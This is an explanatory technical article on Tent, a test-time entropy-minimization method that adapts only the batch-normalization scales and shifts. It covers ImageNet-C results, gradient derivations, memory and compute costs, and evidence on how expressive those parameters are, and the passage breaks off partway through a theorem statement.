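# Why test-time entropy minimization updates only the scale and shift parameters of normalization layers

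## Background: adapting a classifier by making it more confident

Test-time entropy minimization adapts a trained neural network to new data while the network is in use. It requires no labels for the new data and no access to the original training data. The network predicts classes for a batch of test inputs, and a gradient step then changes some of its parameters to make its predictions on that batch more confident. The best-known method is Tent, short for "test entropy", which Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues introduced in *Tent* (2020). Tent updates only a scale and a shift for each channel in the normalization layers. These make up less than 1% of the network's parameters, and the rest stay frozen.

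### Shifted data and no labels

An image classifier learns from labeled examples and works well on images that resemble them, but the images it receives in deployment are often different. *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (Schneider, Rusak and colleagues, 2020) gives the examples of X-ray images from a different acquisition system, dirt on an inspection camera and a sandstorm in front of an autonomous car. Researchers call the training data the source, the new data the target, and the difference between them distribution shift. Most of the experiments on Tent concern covariate shift, in which the images look different but the correct labels stay the same, as when a truck appears in fog.

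Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built the standard tests for this problem. They took the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and applied 15 types of corruption covering noise, blur, weather and digital artifacts. Each type has five levels of severity, so the benchmark, ImageNet-C, has 75 test conditions. CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C were made the same way from the 10,000 test images of each of two smaller datasets, which have 10 and 100 classes.

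ResNet-50, a common convolutional network with 50 layers, misclassifies 23.9% of clean ImageNet images, but its error on ImageNet-C averages 60.8%, based on the accuracy that Schneider and colleagues measured. Many papers instead report the mean corruption error (mCE). For each of the 15 corruptions, one divides the network's total error over the five severities by the same total for AlexNet, an older network. The mCE is the average of these ratios, as a percentage. ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7%, and AlexNet has 100% by construction. Average error and mCE are easy to confuse because both are usually written with a percent sign.

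Most established responses to shift need data that a deployed system may not have. Fine-tuning needs labels for the target images. Domain adaptation trains on labeled source data and unlabeled target data together. Test-time training, an earlier method, updates the network on unlabeled test images through a side task, such as recognizing how far an image has been rotated, but that task must have been part of the original training. Fully test-time adaptation, the setting that Wang and colleagues defined, assumes only the trained model and the unlabeled target data. They note that a developer may ship a model without its training data for reasons of bandwidth, privacy or profit, and that reprocessing that data during testing may take too much computation. Rusak, Schneider and colleagues (2021) give the example of hospitals in *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning*. Developers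 may not know which scanner a system will be used with, and rules may forbid hospitals to share the images developers would need to prepare for it.

### Entropy in place of labels

Without labels, the loss must come from the predictions themselves. A classifier gives each class a probability p, and the entropy of the prediction is

H = −Σ p log p,

with the sum running over the classes. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when every class has the same share. With ten classes and natural logarithms, an even spread gives 2.30. A prediction with 0.9 on one class and the rest spread evenly gives about 0.54. Minimizing H therefore pushes probability toward the class that already leads. Rusak and colleagues describe this as a form of pseudo-labeling, in which a "teacher" network labels the data for a "student" network. In entropy minimization the teacher and the student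 are the same network, and the teacher changes with every update.

*Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2021) aims to make a classifier more accurate by making it more confident. It starts from the observation that, on CIFAR-100-C, predictions with lower entropy are more often right. Corruption also raises entropy and error together. The conference slides compare the average loss and average entropy of an unadapted network across corruption types and levels, and report a rank correlation of 0.61. The changes in loss and entropy after adaptation were much more weakly correlated, at 0.22, and in some conditions entropy fell while the loss rose. Entropy is therefore a fair measure of how severe a shift is, but a considerably poorer guide to whether a particular update has helped.

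Later work has also complicated the explanation. Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024), in *The Entropy Enigma*, used Tent to adapt a network on ImageNet-C images with medium-strength Gaussian noise, and measured accuracy on a separate set of images with the same noise. They repeated the experiment without the images that the network had classified correctly before adaptation. Those images made up 45% of the data and had an average entropy of 1.85, against 2.84 for the full set. If the network learned from confident, correct predictions, removing them should have made the method fail. Accuracy still rose by 10.5 percentage points, compared with 12.4 with the full set.

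Press and colleagues attribute the gain to clustering. Early in adaptation, the network's internal representations of the test images gather into tighter groups, close to those of the training images in each class. Even a wrong prediction can help if it pulls an image toward others of the same class. This explanation implies that the loss would also tighten groups that mix classes. *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (2026) reports that a shift can merge the groups of different classes before adaptation begins, and that entropy minimization then reinforces the mistake.

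Minimizing entropy on a single image has a trivial solution, which is to put all the probability on the top-scoring class, whether or not it is correct. Tent instead averages the entropy over a batch and adjusts parameters that all the images share, so a change has to lower the average entropy of the batch, not just the entropy of one prediction. This makes the trivial solution harder to reach but does not remove it. A network that gives every image the same class with full confidence also has zero entropy, and long adaptation can end in that state, known as collapse.

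### What a batch-normalization layer does

Tent adapts a network through its batch-normalization layers, which most convolutional networks already contain. *Batch Normalization* (Ioffe and Szegedy, 2015) introduced these layers to speed up training. Each layer of a convolutional network produces a stack of feature maps, or channels, and a batch-normalization layer processes each channel separately in two steps.

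It first standardizes the channel's values, using their mean μ and standard deviation σ:

x̂ = (x − μ) / σ.

It then applies a scale γ and a shift β:

y = γx̂ + β.

The layer computes the mean and standard deviation, which are statistics, from data, while the scale γ and shift β are parameters that the network learns by gradient descent along with its other weights. Ioffe and Szegedy added the scale and shift because standardizing alone would limit what a layer can represent. With suitable values of γ and β, the layer can undo the standardization.

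During training, the layer computes μ and σ over all images in the batch and all positions in the feature map. In ordinary testing, it uses fixed values estimated from the training data. Ioffe and Szegedy wanted "the output to depend only on the input, deterministically", and not on the other images in the batch.

Fixed statistics no longer match the data when the data shift. Suppose a channel had a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 in training, and fog changes these to 5 and 0.5. Normalizing with the stored statistics then gives values with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.5, instead of 0 and 1, so every later layer receives inputs unlike those it learned to process. Recomputing μ and σ from the foggy images restores a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 without changing any parameters.

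Schneider and colleagues tested this correction by itself. Recomputing the statistics on the corrupted images raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 50.7% and lowered its mCE from 76.7 to 62.2. Around 8 images were enough to do better than the stored statistics, and 16 to 32 gave most of the benefit. With fewer images the estimates are too noisy, although blending them with the stored values helped even with a single image. Tent needs a reasonable batch size for the same reason, and also because of its loss.

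### The Tent procedure

Tent recomputes the normalization statistics from the test data and learns the scales and shifts by gradient descent. It can start from any trained classifier that is differentiable and outputs probabilities.

1. Collect γ and β from every channel of every normalization layer and hand them to an optimizer. Freeze all other parameters and discard the stored training statistics.
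2. Run a batch of test images through the network. Each normalization layer computes μ and σ from the batch as the images pass through.
3. Compute the entropy of each prediction and average over the batch.
4. Calculate the gradient of that average with respect to γ and β, and take one step that lowers it.
5. Move to the next batch, keeping the new values of γ and β.

Published descriptions differ on two details. Wang and colleagues describe using moving averages of the normalization statistics and repeating the forward pass after each update, so that each batch benefits from its own gradient step. *tent.py*, a copy of the released code that another developer extended to group and layer normalization, uses statistics from the current batch alone and returns the predictions made before the update. With one step per batch, those predictions reflect only what the network learned from earlier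 batches.

The ImageNet experiments used batches of 64 images and a learning rate of 0.00025. Wang and colleagues shuffled the test images, so a typical batch contained many different classes. Batches from a camera in the field won't necessarily be this varied.

### Headline results

The final version of Wang and colleagues' paper reports an error on ImageNet-C of 49.9% for recomputed statistics alone and 44.0% for Tent. (An earlier version gave 51.7% for recomputed statistics, and Schneider and colleagues obtained 49.3%.) The table also includes results on the smaller benchmarks. The CIFAR figures cover only the highest severity and come from adapting on the whole test set before predicting, while the ImageNet-C figures average over all severities and come from adapting batch by batch.

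| Benchmark | No adaptation | Recomputed statistics only | Tent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 40.8% | 17.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 67.2% | 42.6% | 37.3% |
| ImageNet-C | 60.8% (Schneider and colleagues) | 49.9% | 44.0% |

On all three benchmarks, most of the improvement comes from recomputing the normalization statistics, which involves no learning. The gradient updates to γ and β add between 3 and 6 percentage points. The fair baseline for comparing which parameters to update is therefore the network with recomputed statistics, since a method can do much better than the unadapted network without gaining anything from its gradient steps. Under the most severe Gaussian noise, Tent still misclassifies about three-quarters of the ImageNet images.

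### Online, episodic and offline adaptation

The same update can run on different schedules. In online adaptation, the network processes each batch once, in order, and keeps its updates for the next batch. In episodic adaptation, it returns to its original parameters before each new batch or image. In offline adaptation, it updates on the entire test set before making its final predictions. *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, He and Tan, 2023) organizes the field around these cases, under slightly different names.

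Offline adaptation lowers Tent's ImageNet-C error further, to 42.3%, but it requires all the test data in advance. Online adaptation suits a continuous stream but carries more risk. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (Maharana, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) describes how, when conditions keep changing, the network gradually loses what it learned in training and errors from early updates feed into later ones.

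Episodic adaptation avoids both by discarding every update, so it learns nothing from one input that could help with the next. *When Can Test-Time Adaptation Help Zero-Shot CT Vision-Language Models?* (2026) uses this approach on medical scans, resetting the scales and shifts for each scan and then taking a small number of gradient steps. The number of steps matters if a program returns the predictions from before its last step. In its episodic mode with the default setting, *tent.py* resets before each batch, takes one step and returns the predictions from before that step, so the recomputed statistics affect its answers but the gradient never does.

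### Why only the scales and shifts?

The entropy loss can be minimized by updating any of a network's parameters. Earlier researchers had used it during training, alongside other losses, and had generally updated all the weights. Wang and colleagues gave two reasons for not doing the same at test time. First, in the fully test-time setting the weights are "the only representation of the training/source data", so changing them could make the network drift from its original task with nothing available to correct it. Second, a deep network is nonlinear and has many weights, which makes updating all of them "too sensitive and inefficient for test-time usage". Scales and shifts are few, and each acts linearly on its own channel. In a brief test in their paper, updating all the weights never improved on the unadapted network.

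These arguments are plausible, but they only support updating a small, well-behaved set of parameters and don't show that γ and β are the best such set. Convenience also played a part, since the normalization layers were already there. The choice has nonetheless become something of a convention. *AcTTA* (2026) observes that most methods still concentrate on normalization layers or feature statistics, and *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) uses the original Tent as a standard baseline.

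According to a comment in *tent.py*, "other choices of parameterization are possible!", although a check in the same file stops the program if every parameter is set to be updated. The main alternatives are to update all the weights, only the classifier head (the last linear layer, which turns features into class scores), only the biases (the constants that layers add to their outputs), or only selected layers.

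## Setting up the update: gradients, parameter counts and cost

Each Tent step requires the gradient of the average entropy with respect to every scale and shift parameter in the network. Backpropagation calculates these gradients layer by layer, starting at the class scores and working backward. The gradient formulas show why Tent still needs a lot of memory even though it updates so few parameters.

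### From the entropy to the class scores

The last layer of a classifier produces one score, or logit, z for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

p_j = exp(z_j) / Σ_k exp(z_k).

Raising one logit raises the probability of its class and lowers the others. In symbols, ∂p_k/∂z_j = p_k(1[k=j] − p_j), where 1[k=j] equals 1 if k and j are the same class and 0 otherwise. Applying the chain rule to H = −Σ p_k log p_k gives

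∂H/∂z_j = −Σ_k (log p_k + 1) p_k (1[k=j] − p_j) = −p_j (log p_j + H).

The sign of this gradient depends on whether p_j is above or below e^(−H). A step that lowers the entropy raises the logits of classes above that threshold and lowers the rest. Usually only the leading class is above it. But if two classes have probabilities of 0.45 each and another has 0.10, the threshold is 0.39, and the step raises both leading logits, moving the prediction away from the unlikely class without favoring either of the other two.

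The gradient is zero when all classes have equal probability, and it approaches zero as one class approaches certainty. With two classes it is largest when the leading class has a probability of about 0.82. Predictions that are almost even or almost certain therefore have little influence on the update.

Take an image with logits of 2, 1 and 0 for three classes. Its entropy is 0.832.

| Class | Logit | Probability | Gradient |
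|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.665 | −0.283 |
| B | 1 | 0.245 | 0.141 |
| C | 0 | 0.090 | 0.142 |

Gradient descent subtracts the gradient, so A's logit should rise and the other two should fall, by almost the same amount. The three gradients sum to zero because adding a constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

### From the class scores to one channel

Tent can change the logits only through the scale and shift of each channel, y = γx̂ + β. Backpropagation delivers a gradient δ = ∂L/∂y for each output value, where L is the average entropy of the batch. All images and all positions in the feature map share the same γ and β, so their contributions add up:

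∂L/∂γ = Σ δ x̂ and ∂L/∂β = Σ δ.

The optimizer then updates γ ← γ − η ∂L/∂γ and β ← β − η ∂L/∂β, where η is the learning rate. (A diagram in Wang and colleagues' paper prints a plus sign in both updates and leaves out the learning rate. Taken literally, that would increase the entropy. The text and the code both minimize it.)

To continue the example, suppose that a channel feeds directly into the last layer, with weights of 0.5 for class A, −0.5 for B and 0 for C. The image has a normalized value of 1.5 in this channel, and the channel starts with γ = 1 and β = 0. The incoming gradient is

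δ = 0.5 × (−0.283) − 0.5 × 0.141 = −0.212.

The gradient is −0.212 × 1.5 = −0.318 for the scale and −0.212 for the shift. With a learning rate of 0.1, far larger than Tent uses, the scale rises to 1.032 and the shift to 0.021. The probability of class A rises from 0.665 to 0.678, and the entropy falls from 0.832 to 0.818.

Now add an image with logits of 1, 2 and 0 and a normalized value of −1.5 in the same channel. Its incoming gradient is +0.212. It contributes −0.318 to the scale's gradient, the same as the other image, but +0.212 to the shift's gradient, which cancels the other image's contribution. The update stretches the channel, making both predictions more confident, and leaves its center alone. (Averaging the entropy over two images halves all these numbers but doesn't change their signs.)

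Most channels lie further from the output, and the gradient has to pass through other layers to reach them. Frozen convolutions pass it back through their fixed weights. A batch-normalization layer that computes its statistics from the current batch has to account for the fact that changing one input also changes μ and σ. For a channel with M values across the batch,

∂L/∂x = (γ/σ) [δ − (1/M) ∂L/∂β − (x̂/M) ∂L/∂γ],

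leaving out the small constant that prevents division by zero. The gradients for the scale and the shift both appear in this formula. The layer needs these two sums anyway to pass the gradient further back, so obtaining them for the update costs almost nothing. It also needs the normalized values x̂, which is where the memory goes.

### What the code freezes and enables

The following PyTorch code condenses *tent.py* for a network with batch normalization.

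```python
model.train()
model.requires_grad_(False)            # freeze every parameter

params = []
for layer in model.modules():
    if isinstance(layer, nn.BatchNorm2d):
        layer.requires_grad_(True)     # enable scale and shift
        params += [layer.weight, layer.bias]
        layer.track_running_stats = False
        layer.running_mean = layer.running_var = None

optimizer = torch.optim.SGD(params, lr=0.00025, momentum=0.9)

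for images in test_stream:
    log_p = model(images).log_softmax(1)
    predictions = log_p.argmax(1)
    loss = -(log_p.exp() * log_p).sum(1).mean()
    optimizer.zero_grad()
    loss.backward()
    optimizer.step()
```

PyTorch calls the scale "weight" and the shift "bias". Deleting the running mean and variance makes each normalization layer use statistics from the current batch. Turning off `requires_grad` for a convolution stops PyTorch from computing gradients for its weights, but the entropy gradient still passes through the convolution to earlier layers.

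Calling `model.train()` also switches on dropout, which randomly sets features to zero. ResNet-50 has no dropout, but a network with dropout would make noisier predictions. *tent.py* collects parameters from group and layer normalization too, but its final check stops the program unless the network has at least one two-dimensional batch-normalization layer.

The file also copies the model's complete state at the start so that it can reset the model later. For ResNet-50, this copy takes about 102 MB. Only the scales and shifts change, so saving those alone would take about 0.2 MB.

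### Counting the parameters of ResNet-50

ResNet-50 has 53 batch-normalization layers, one after each convolution. Together they normalize 26,560 channels, each with one scale and one shift. That makes 53,120 parameters out of about 25.56 million, or 0.21%. The table breaks these counts down by the network's first convolution and its four stages. The last column gives the number of normalized values the network produces for one 224 × 224 pixel image.

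| Part of the network | Normalization layers | Channels | Scales and shifts | Normalized values per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 1 | 64 | 128 | 0.8 million |
| Stage 1 | 10 | 1,408 | 2,816 | 4.4 million |
| Stage 2 | 13 | 3,584 | 7,168 | 3.1 million |
| Stage 3 | 19 | 10,240 | 20,480 | 2.2 million |
| Stage 4 | 10 | 11,264 | 22,528 | 0.6 million |
| Total | 53 | 26,560 | 53,120 | 11.1 million |

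Stage 4 has 42% of the scales and shifts but only 6% of the normalized values, because its feature maps are small. The first convolution and stage 1 together have less than 6% of the scales and shifts but 47% of the normalized values. Updating only the later layers would therefore save far more memory than their share of the parameters suggests.

### What a small parameter count saves

Wang and colleagues say that adapting γ and β is efficient because there are few of them. This is right for the storage of gradients and optimizer state. An optimizer with momentum stores one extra number per parameter, and Adam, which they used on the smaller datasets, stores two. In standard 32-bit precision, the gradients for ResNet-50's scales and shifts take 0.2 MB, compared with 102 MB for all the weights.

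The saving in arithmetic is smaller. Training a convolution takes three operations of roughly similar size: the forward pass, the gradient with respect to the layer's input, and the gradient with respect to its weights. Tent skips only the last, so it should need about two-thirds as much arithmetic as a full update and twice as much as ordinary inference. *SURGEON* (Ma, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports this doubling for ResNet-50, from 4.1 to 8.2 billion operations per image.

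Tent needs much less computation than methods that retrain on source data. In one of Wang and colleagues' experiments, a classifier trained on photographs of house numbers had to adapt to handwritten digits. The domain-adaptation methods went through both datasets for ten epochs, and the source dataset was about seven times the size of the target. Tent went through the target data once, using roughly 80 times less computation. Later measurements do not support Wang and colleagues' further claim that online Tent rivals the efficiency of inference without adaptation.

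### Why the memory cost remains high

During inference, a network can discard each layer's output, or activation, once the next layers have used it, but for backpropagation it has to keep some activations until the gradient returns. *EcoTTA* (Song, Lee and colleagues, 2023) explains which ones using the example of a linear layer with input f and weights W. Computing the gradient of W requires f, but passing the gradient back to the layer's input requires only W, so a frozen linear layer can discard its input.

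This rule helps Tent's frozen convolutions but not its normalization layers. Each normalization layer has to store x̂, which has one value per channel, image and position, however few parameters the layer has. According to *MECTA* (Hong, Lyu and colleagues, 2023), inference through these layers needs enough memory for the largest set of values in any one layer, while adaptation needs enough for the sets from all layers combined.

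The memory figures for ResNet-50 follow from the counts above. For 64 images, storing 11.1 million normalized values per image at four bytes each takes 2,713 MB, and the largest single layer takes 196 MB (1 MB is 1,048,576 bytes here). Ma and colleagues report 2,714 MB for Tent and 196 MB for recomputing statistics alone. They used a ResNet-50 trained for extra robustness and tested it on ImageNet-C at the highest severity, one corruption after another.

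| Method | Parameters updated | Stored activations | Operations per image | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputed statistics | None | 196 MB | 4.1 billion | 60.5% |
| Tent | Scales and shifts | 2,714 MB | 8.2 billion | 55.2% |
| CoTTA | All weights | 5,317 MB | 103.7 billion | 54.4% |
| SURGEON, normalization layers only | Scales and shifts | 912 MB | 9.7 billion | 55.2% |
| SURGEON, all layers | All weights | 1,125 MB | 13.4 billion | 55.5% |

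CoTTA, a method from 2022, updates every weight and averages predictions over many altered versions of each image. The averaging accounts for most of its computation. Tent stores half as many activations as CoTTA. Ma and colleagues found about the same ratio for plain entropy minimization on smaller networks. With a WideResNet-28 on CIFAR-10-C, a full update used 3,697 MB and Tent used 1,762 MB. Updating 0.2% of the parameters therefore takes about half the activation memory of updating all of them, but still takes 14 times as much as inference.

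Other groups report different memory multiples because they count different things. Hong and colleagues found that adapting ResNet-50 with a batch of 64 took more than five times the memory of inference. Song and colleagues counted both weights and activations and reported 1,486 MB for Tent on ImageNet-C, against 91 MB without adaptation. That baseline is close to the size of the weights alone, so the 16-fold ratio probably overstates the difference on a real device. All three groups attribute the extra memory to stored activations, and *FoCTTA* (2025) identifies stored activations and large batches as the bottleneck.

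The number of updated parameters does not reliably predict how much memory an update needs. ResNet-50's classifier head has about 2.05 million parameters, 39 times as many as all the scales and shifts. Yet updating the head would require storing only 2,048 features per image, because backpropagation would not have to continue through the rest of the network.

### Measured running time

Running time tends to more than double, even though the arithmetic only doubles. Song and colleagues timed ResNet-50 on all 15 corruptions of CIFAR-100-C using an NVIDIA 2080 Ti graphics card. Including image loading, it took 1 minute 8 seconds without adaptation, 4 minutes 2 seconds with Tent and 38 minutes 24 seconds with CoTTA. Tent therefore took about 3.6 times as long as the unadapted network, and CoTTA took almost ten times as long as Tent.

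On a Jetson Xavier NX, a small computer for devices such as robots and cameras, Ma and colleagues compared Tent with recomputed statistics alone. Tent's gradient step reduced the error from 44.0% to 41.9%, but made processing a batch of eight small images take 2.6 times as long, 65.6 milliseconds instead of 25.4.

The slowdown also depends on the processor. In the tests of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10-C reported in *Tempora* (2026), Tent's adaptation took about as long as inference on an RTX 4080 graphics card. On the main processor of a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer, it took 2.74 times as long as inference (1,331 milliseconds per batch, against 487). *Tempora* attributes the gap to weaker hardware and less optimized software. When images arrive at a fixed rate, this delay matters as much as accuracy, and the best method on the Pi recomputed normalization statistics without gradients.

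### Reducing the memory

The simplest way to save memory is to use smaller batches, since stored activations grow in proportion to the number of images. But smaller batches also make batch normalization's statistics less reliable. Song and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100-C with a WideResNet-40, which misclassified 69.7% of the images without adaptation. They also tried blending the batch statistics with the stored training statistics. The table gives the error for each batch size.

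| Method | 16 images | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 40.9% | 47.8% | 58.6% | 82.2% | 99.0% |
| Blended statistics, no gradient | 39.1% | 41.2% | 45.2% | 49.0% | 54.0% |
| Tent with blended statistics | 38.2% | 40.2% | 43.2% | 47.7% | 52.2% |

Ordinary Tent had an error of 38.3% with batches of 64. Blending therefore allows batches of 16, which need roughly a quarter of the activation memory, with no loss of accuracy. The gradient step contributes little in this setting, improving on blended statistics alone by two percentage points or less at every batch size in the table.

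Layer normalization avoids this trade-off because it computes its statistics within each image. A program can process images one at a time, add up their gradients and update once, with practically the same result as a full batch. *Universal Test-time Adaptation through Weight Ensembling, Diversity Weighting, and Prior Correction* (2023) tests this on ImageNet-R, a collection of artistic and other unusual renditions of ImageNet classes. For a vision transformer (ViT-B/16), processing images one at a time reduced Tent's peak memory from 6.36 GB to 0.44 GB, and the error stayed at 53.3%. This would not work with batch normalization, because the statistics would come from a single image instead of the whole batch.

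A program can also use gradient checkpointing, which discards activations during the forward pass and recomputes them later to compute the gradient. In Ma and colleagues' comparison on the Jetson, a baseline with checkpointing stored 62 MB of activations, compared with 109 MB for Tent, but took 118 milliseconds per batch instead of 66.

Several methods save memory by storing fewer values for computing gradients. MECTA, proposed by Hong and colleagues, uses smaller batches, randomly drops the stored values of some channels and stops updating layers whose statistics have settled. A channel without stored values gets no gradient in that step, but the prediction still uses the complete network. Hong and colleagues report at least 70% less memory for ResNet-50 on ImageNet with comparable accuracy. Ma and colleagues could not reproduce that accuracy in their comparison, where MECTA had an average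 error of 70.1%, against 55.2% for Tent. MECTA's error had a standard deviation of 10.5 points across different orders of the corruptions, which suggests that some runs failed badly.

SURGEON, Ma and colleagues' method, discards a different share of the activations in each layer, keeping more where the gradients are large and fewer where the activations take up a lot of memory. When it updated only the normalization layers, it matched Tent's error on ImageNet-C with a third of the stored activations. The version that updates all the weights also needed less than half of Tent's activation memory, though it required more arithmetic. If memory is the main concern, choosing which activations to keep may save more than restricting the update to scales and shifts.

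EcoTTA instead attaches small trainable networks to a frozen one. Its smaller version used 438 MB of memory with ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, compared with 1,486 MB for Tent, and made slightly fewer errors. But the added networks need a few epochs of training on source data before deployment, so the method doesn't suit someone who has the trained model but not that data.

### Devices that cannot run the update

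Tent may not run at all on some hardware. Cha, Kwon and Lee (2026), in *Test-Time Adaptation of Quantized ViTs via Single-Pass Quantizer-Aligned Recalibration*, studied vision transformers whose weights and activations they had reduced to a few bits each. On a Jetson Orin Nano with 8 GB of memory, methods that use backpropagation ran out of memory with batches of 64. Their own method corrects the mean and spread of activations in one forward pass, without changing any parameters, and adds only 0.17 MB.

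Microcontrollers present a more basic obstacle. Rehan, Ali and colleagues (2026) explain in *FORGE* that developers usually merge each batch-normalization layer into the convolution before it to speed up inference. The merged convolution has weights W′ = Wγ/σ and a bias b′ = β − μγ/σ, again leaving out the small constant. On clean data it gives the same output as the original pair of layers. But γ, β, μ and σ no longer exist as separate values, so Tent has nothing to update, and the software on these chips usually cannot compute gradients either. Other researchers have trained networks on microcontrollers, but they had to add gradient computation back, which required considerable memory and processing.

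Rehan and colleagues instead save two constants per channel when merging the layers, and use them to restore each channel's original mean and spread as the data shift. On CIFAR-10-C this raised accuracy by 20.9 percentage points, compared with 24.9 for Tent on the unmerged, full-precision network. On an ESP32-S3 microcontroller, the correction took 21.9 milliseconds and added 6.8% to the energy used for inference.

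## What one scale and one shift per channel can change

Tent adjusts 53,120 of ResNet-50's parameters and freezes the other 25.5 million or so. Wang and colleagues write that test-time adaptation needs parameters that are "both expressive and reliable". Parameters are more expressive if changing them lets the network compute a wider range of functions, and it is not obvious that scales and shifts are expressive enough.

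### Amplifying, muting and re-thresholding a channel

A convolution applies a set of filters to its input, and each filter produces one channel. The filter acts as a detector for some pattern, such as an edge at a certain angle. After normalization, the scale and shift adjust the detector's response x̂. In most convolutional networks a ReLU comes next, a function that replaces negative values with zero, so the channel's output is

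ReLU(γx̂ + β).

Suppose a layer has two channels, one for stripes and one for spots. The table shows the spots channel's output for three values of x̂.

| Scale and shift | x̂ = −0.5 | x̂ = 0.5 | x̂ = 1.5 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1, β = 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | Original response |
| γ = 2, β = 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | Amplified |
| γ = 0, β = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Muted |
| γ = 1, β = −0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | Higher threshold |
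| γ = −1, β = 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | Responds when spots are absent |

With a positive scale, the channel is active whenever x̂ exceeds −β/γ. Changing this channel's scale or shift does not affect the stripes channel. For a whole layer, the operation is y = Γx̂ + β, where Γ is a diagonal matrix of the scales, so each output channel depends on only one input channel.

This matters when a shift mixes signals. Let s₁ and s₂ be the clean values for stripes and spots, each either 1 or −1, with all four combinations equally common. Suppose that a corruption makes the stripes detector pick up half of the spots signal, so that

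x₁ = s₁ + 0.5s₂ and x₂ = s₂.

The stripes channel now reads 1.5 or 0.5 when stripes are present, depending on the spots. Subtracting half of the spots channel would correct this, but that needs an off-diagonal entry. The best available scale, by least squares, is 0.8, which gives 1.2 and 0.4 where both values should be 1. Recomputing the normalization statistics doesn't solve the problem either, because the corruption has raised the correlation between the channels from 0 to 0.45, and standardizing, shifting and positive scaling don't change correlation.

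Later layers can partly compensate for this, because a frozen convolution mixes channels with fixed weights and Tent can change the channels it receives. Suppose, ignoring the ReLU, that the corruption makes the stripes channel output s₁ + 0.5s₂. A unit in the next layer that adds stripes and spots then computes s₁ + 1.5s₂, and a spots scale of 0.5 restores s₁ + s₂. But a unit that subtracts spots from stripes would need a spots scale of 1.5, and no single scale corrects both units. Scales and shifts also can't produce a response to a pattern that none of the layer's filters detects.

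In a network without skip connections, doubling every scale and shift in one batch-normalization layer has no effect if another such layer follows. The ReLU and the convolution pass the doubling on, and the next normalization layer divides it out when it recomputes σ. Doubling the scales and shifts in the last normalization layer doubles the class scores, if we ignore the classifier head's biases. Every prediction then becomes more confident but keeps its class, so entropy falls while accuracy stays the same.

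### Conditioning a network on a question

Wang and colleagues cite *FiLM* (Perez, Strub and colleagues, 2017) as earlier evidence that channel-wise modulation is flexible enough to adapt a network to different tasks. *FiLM*, short for feature-wise linear modulation, uses CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated images of simple objects with questions such as "How many green objects are the same size as the green metallic block?"

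One network reads the question and outputs a scale and a shift for each of the 128 channels in each of four blocks of a second network, which processes the image. The question can influence the answer only through these 1,024 numbers. The system answered 97.7% of the questions correctly, compared with 92.6% for humans. Its 2.3% error rate was about half the previous low of 4.5% among methods that used no extra supervision.

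Each scale applies equally at every position in the image, yet the features the network used to answer came mostly from areas near the relevant objects. Perez and colleagues explain that amplifying a relevant feature produces large activations wherever that feature occurs. Modulating channels can therefore indirectly focus the network on parts of an image.

FiLM generalizes earlier methods that varied the scales and shifts of normalization layers, for example to change the style of an image. Perez and colleagues found that FiLM's scaling and shifting also work when they do not directly follow normalization. Normalization layers are therefore a convenient place for Tent's parameters, but not the only possible one.

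FiLM had advantages that Tent lacks. Perez and colleagues trained the image network together with the modulation, using correct answers, so the network could learn features suited to being scaled and shifted. The network also received new scales and shifts for every question, whereas Tent applies one set to all the images in a batch.

### Training only the scales and shifts of a random network

Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020), in *Training BatchNorm and Only BatchNorm*, tested what the scales and shifts can do without learned features. They gave ResNets random weights, froze all of those weights, including the last layer's, and trained only the scales and shifts. Training used labels and lasted 160 passes through CIFAR-10 or 90 through ImageNet.

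A ResNet with 110 layers reached 69.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with about 8,300 trainable parameters. Training all 1.7 million gave 93.3%, and guessing would give 10%. Accuracy rose with more random features, from 48% with 14 layers to 82% with 866. On ImageNet, Frankle and colleagues counted a prediction as correct if the right class had one of the five highest scores. By this measure, ResNet-50 reached 17% and ResNet-200 reached 32%.

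To test whether the number of trainable parameters could explain these results, Frankle and colleagues also trained two randomly chosen weights per channel instead of the scale and shift. Accuracy was 17 to 21 percentage points lower on CIFAR-10 and never exceeded 4% on ImageNet. Matching the scale and shift on CIFAR-10 took 8 random weights per channel in the shallower networks and 16 in the deeper ones.

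Training only the output layer did even worse. ResNet-200 reached 2.7% accuracy on ImageNet this way, although that layer has about 2 million parameters. The output layer can only combine the network's final features, while scales and shifts act throughout the network. The two are complementary, and training them together raised accuracy to as much as 57%.

The trained networks used the operations in the table above. In the 110-layer network, 27% of the scales ended up within 0.01 of zero, compared with 4% when all parameters were trainable. Setting these scales to exactly zero did not reduce accuracy, so training had effectively muted those channels. About a quarter of the scales were negative.

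Training only the scales and shifts is not always the best use of a parameter budget, however. Small ResNets with a similar total number of parameters, all trainable, did better by as much as 5 to 10 percentage points. In some of the shallower networks, training the output layer and the convolutions in the skip connections also beat training the scales and shifts, though with far more parameters.

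The experiment suggests that when Tent performs poorly, limited capacity alone is unlikely to be the cause. If scales and shifts can turn random filters into a classifier that is right 82% of the time, they should be able to change a trained one substantially. But Frankle and colleagues trained with labels and made many passes through the data. Under a less reliable loss, the same parameters could just as easily mute channels the network needs.

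### A theorem on expressive power

Giannou, Rajput and Papailiopoulos (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Tuning Only the Normalization Layers*, proved that scales and shifts can in principle make a random network compute the same function as any smaller one. Their main theorem concerns fully connected networks with ReLUs. Let the target network g have l layers of width d, with weight matrices of norm at most 1. Take a random network f with 2l layers whose widths alternate between d² and d. With probability 1, there are scales and shifts for which

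f(x) = g(x) for every input x with norm at most 1.

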